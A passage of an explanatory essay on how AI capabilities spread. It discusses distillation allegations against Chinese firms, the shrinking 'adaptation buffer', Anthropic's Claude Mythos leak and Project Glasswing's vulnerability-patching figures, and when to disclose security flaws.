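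Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates. They list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But several came out after R1, and two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used later models for updates, but not for the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, so the basic allegation could still be true. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though its training data included web pages with many answers those models had written. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 are therefore an imperfect measure of what an imitator can do with an idea alone.

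None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. TechRadar reported that the embassy had also denied earlier accusations and said that China valued intellectual property. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic's claims reflect anxiety about losing its lead. Distillation is common, but his reply doesn't address the complaint, which is about fake accounts and the use of a competitor's model against its terms.

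The agencies advise developers to watch for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to exchange information with cloud companies, since each may see only part of a campaign. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Distillers may notice the change, because the agencies say distillers already test the quality of what they collect.

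A developer has even less control once a competitor publishes a distilled model. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3's weights are open, so if the allegation is true, anyone can download a model trained partly on Claude's outputs. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model before selling access to it is a better safeguard here, because competitors can't distill knowledge the model lacks.

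### How long defenders have

In April 2025 Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argued that governments could not delay the spread of AI capabilities for long without very intrusive controls, and should use the buffer to prepare.

The buffer ends partly because training gets cheaper. In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described how more efficient computing lets more developers afford a given level of capability, while also letting those with the most computing power go further. The largest developers therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first. This gives everyone else some warning, provided those developers look for such capabilities and tell others what they find.

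Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Suppose the first model with some dangerous skill cost $100 million to train. If that trend held, matching it would cost $50 million after eight months, $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper.

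Most people won't need to train anything, because they can wait for an open-weight model that is just as capable. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a combined score from many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as good as Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

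The average gap between open-weight and closed models can be misleading for any one skill. An open-weight model may match a closed one on general tests and still be much worse at a long, difficult task such as breaking into a company's network. Estimates of the gap also usually count from the closed model's public release, although its developer may have been using it privately for months. A developer that warns others as soon as it sees a dangerous capability can therefore give them more time than the published gap suggests.

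Theft gives the thief a model's capabilities before open-weight models catch up. Suppose that in January someone steals a model six months ahead of the open-weight ones. Until July, the thief can do things that few others can. After that, anyone can download an equally good model, so the thief loses that advantage. But the stolen model can still find every flaw it could find in January, and many more people can now look for the same flaws. The danger falls only if software owners have fixed those flaws by July.

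A few months may be enough to fix a program, but health agencies can't develop, test and stockpile a vaccine in that time. A developer may not be able to lengthen the buffer by moving further ahead. Bostrom argued, in discussing military research, that if a country can't keep secrets more than about one generation ahead of its rivals, inventing new weapons faster may only speed up both sides. Distillation could have a similar effect in AI, because rivals can learn from each stronger model as soon as its developer sells access to it.

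### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use the buffer deliberately, but a mistake made its plan public early. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The software behind its website made files public by default. One file, a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic closed the store and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

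The files revealed that such a model was possible, but not how Anthropic had trained it, and nobody got the weights. Anthropic was already preparing to announce the model, so rivals probably learned little that they wouldn't have heard soon afterwards. The outsiders who started using Mythos itself in April had something much more useful than the files.

On April 7, twelve days after the leak became public, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The announcement also described flaws that the model had found and developers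 had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Companies that fixed their own software made good progress. According to the first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Customers using another Anthropic model to check their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

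Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, was a harder problem. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table compares its totals from May 22 and November 2. The May totals are from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted on a security mailing list by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November totals are from Anthropic (2026).

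| Flaws in open-source projects | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled. Over those 164 days, the count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the count of patched flaws by about 3. At that patching rate, the projects would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches and because nobody had independently checked 3,225 of the reports before Anthropic sent them, so some will be false alarms.

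More reports are on the way, because by November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 percent of those to be real. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they were already struggling with many poor AI-written bug reports. Finding flaws had become much easier, but people still had to confirm each one, design a repair and check that it didn't break anything else.

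Critics doubted the importance of the findings and the quality of the data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to judge its work. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. On this last point, Anthropic cites contrary evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

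Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings. He reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the list included 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard gave 421. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The counts of serious flaws based on Claude's own ratings are therefore probably too high, but many flaws remain serious by the maintainers' ratings.

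Anthropic also warns that the patches it counts may not be widely installed, which was the problem with EternalBlue. For example, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program used by billions of devices, that could have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers have fixed wolfSSL, but many of those devices are probably routers, appliances and industrial equipment whose owners rarely update them.

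Anthropic gradually widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. Each expansion lets more defenders look for flaws in their own systems, but also gives more people a chance to misuse the model or let someone else gain access to it.

### When to publish and when to keep quiet

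The case for disclosure is that people can't repair a weakness they don't know about. By keeping EternalBlue secret, the NSA was able to gather intelligence with it for years, but it also left every Windows user exposed to anyone who found the same flaw or stole the tool. If the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, most vulnerable computers would probably have been patched or replaced by 2017.

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely others are to find it independently. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them within a year. At that rate, only about a quarter would become known over five years. That estimate is less reassuring now that many people can run similar AI models on the same code. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched a flaw before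 Anthropic reported it. If defenders can find the same flaws this easily, attackers probably can too, which makes it more important to tell maintainers quickly.

Secrecy is most justified before most users have installed a fix, when a detailed public description mainly helps attackers. Security researchers usually tell the software's developer privately, then publish the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a flaw quiet indefinitely and would have little reason to hurry. But a deadline designed for occasional discoveries may be too short for a volunteer developer who receives hundreds of reports at once.

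Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before releasing the details. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so it doesn't help attackers. Once the details are public, anyone can hash them and confirm that Anthropic had recorded the same description earlier. However, a company can't learn from the hash which of its programs is at risk, and Anthropic can't use it to answer Schneier's complaint until the details come out.

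The existence of a capability is much harder to keep secret. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. Something similar happened when the licensing body for Blu-ray discs demanded the removal of its leaked key. Publicity also carries a risk, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. An attacker has countless possible methods to choose from, and public debate about the most dangerous ones can narrow the search, even if every fact discussed was already available.

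The case for keeping a method secret is stronger when there is nothing to patch. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of how researchers had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The experiments were already public knowledge. Supporters of full publication argued that health workers needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, while opponents feared that someone would repeat the work. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after the researchers revised their papers, and the journals published both that year. If that decision had proved wrong, the journals could not have withdrawn the details. Few laboratories needed the full method, so sharing it privately with those that did would have kept much of the benefit, although officials had trouble working out who should qualify and how to enforce the limits.

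Training methods for AI models also cannot be patched, and the example of reasoning models suggests that hiding a method from well-funded competitors delays them by a few months. Anthropic's approach to Mythos seems sensible for this kind of capability. The company told the public that the capability existed, reported individual flaws privately, and withheld the model from most people while the owners of the affected systems fixed the flaws. The extra time helps only if maintainers have enough people to make the repairs, so funding that work may do more good than a few more weeks of secrecy.
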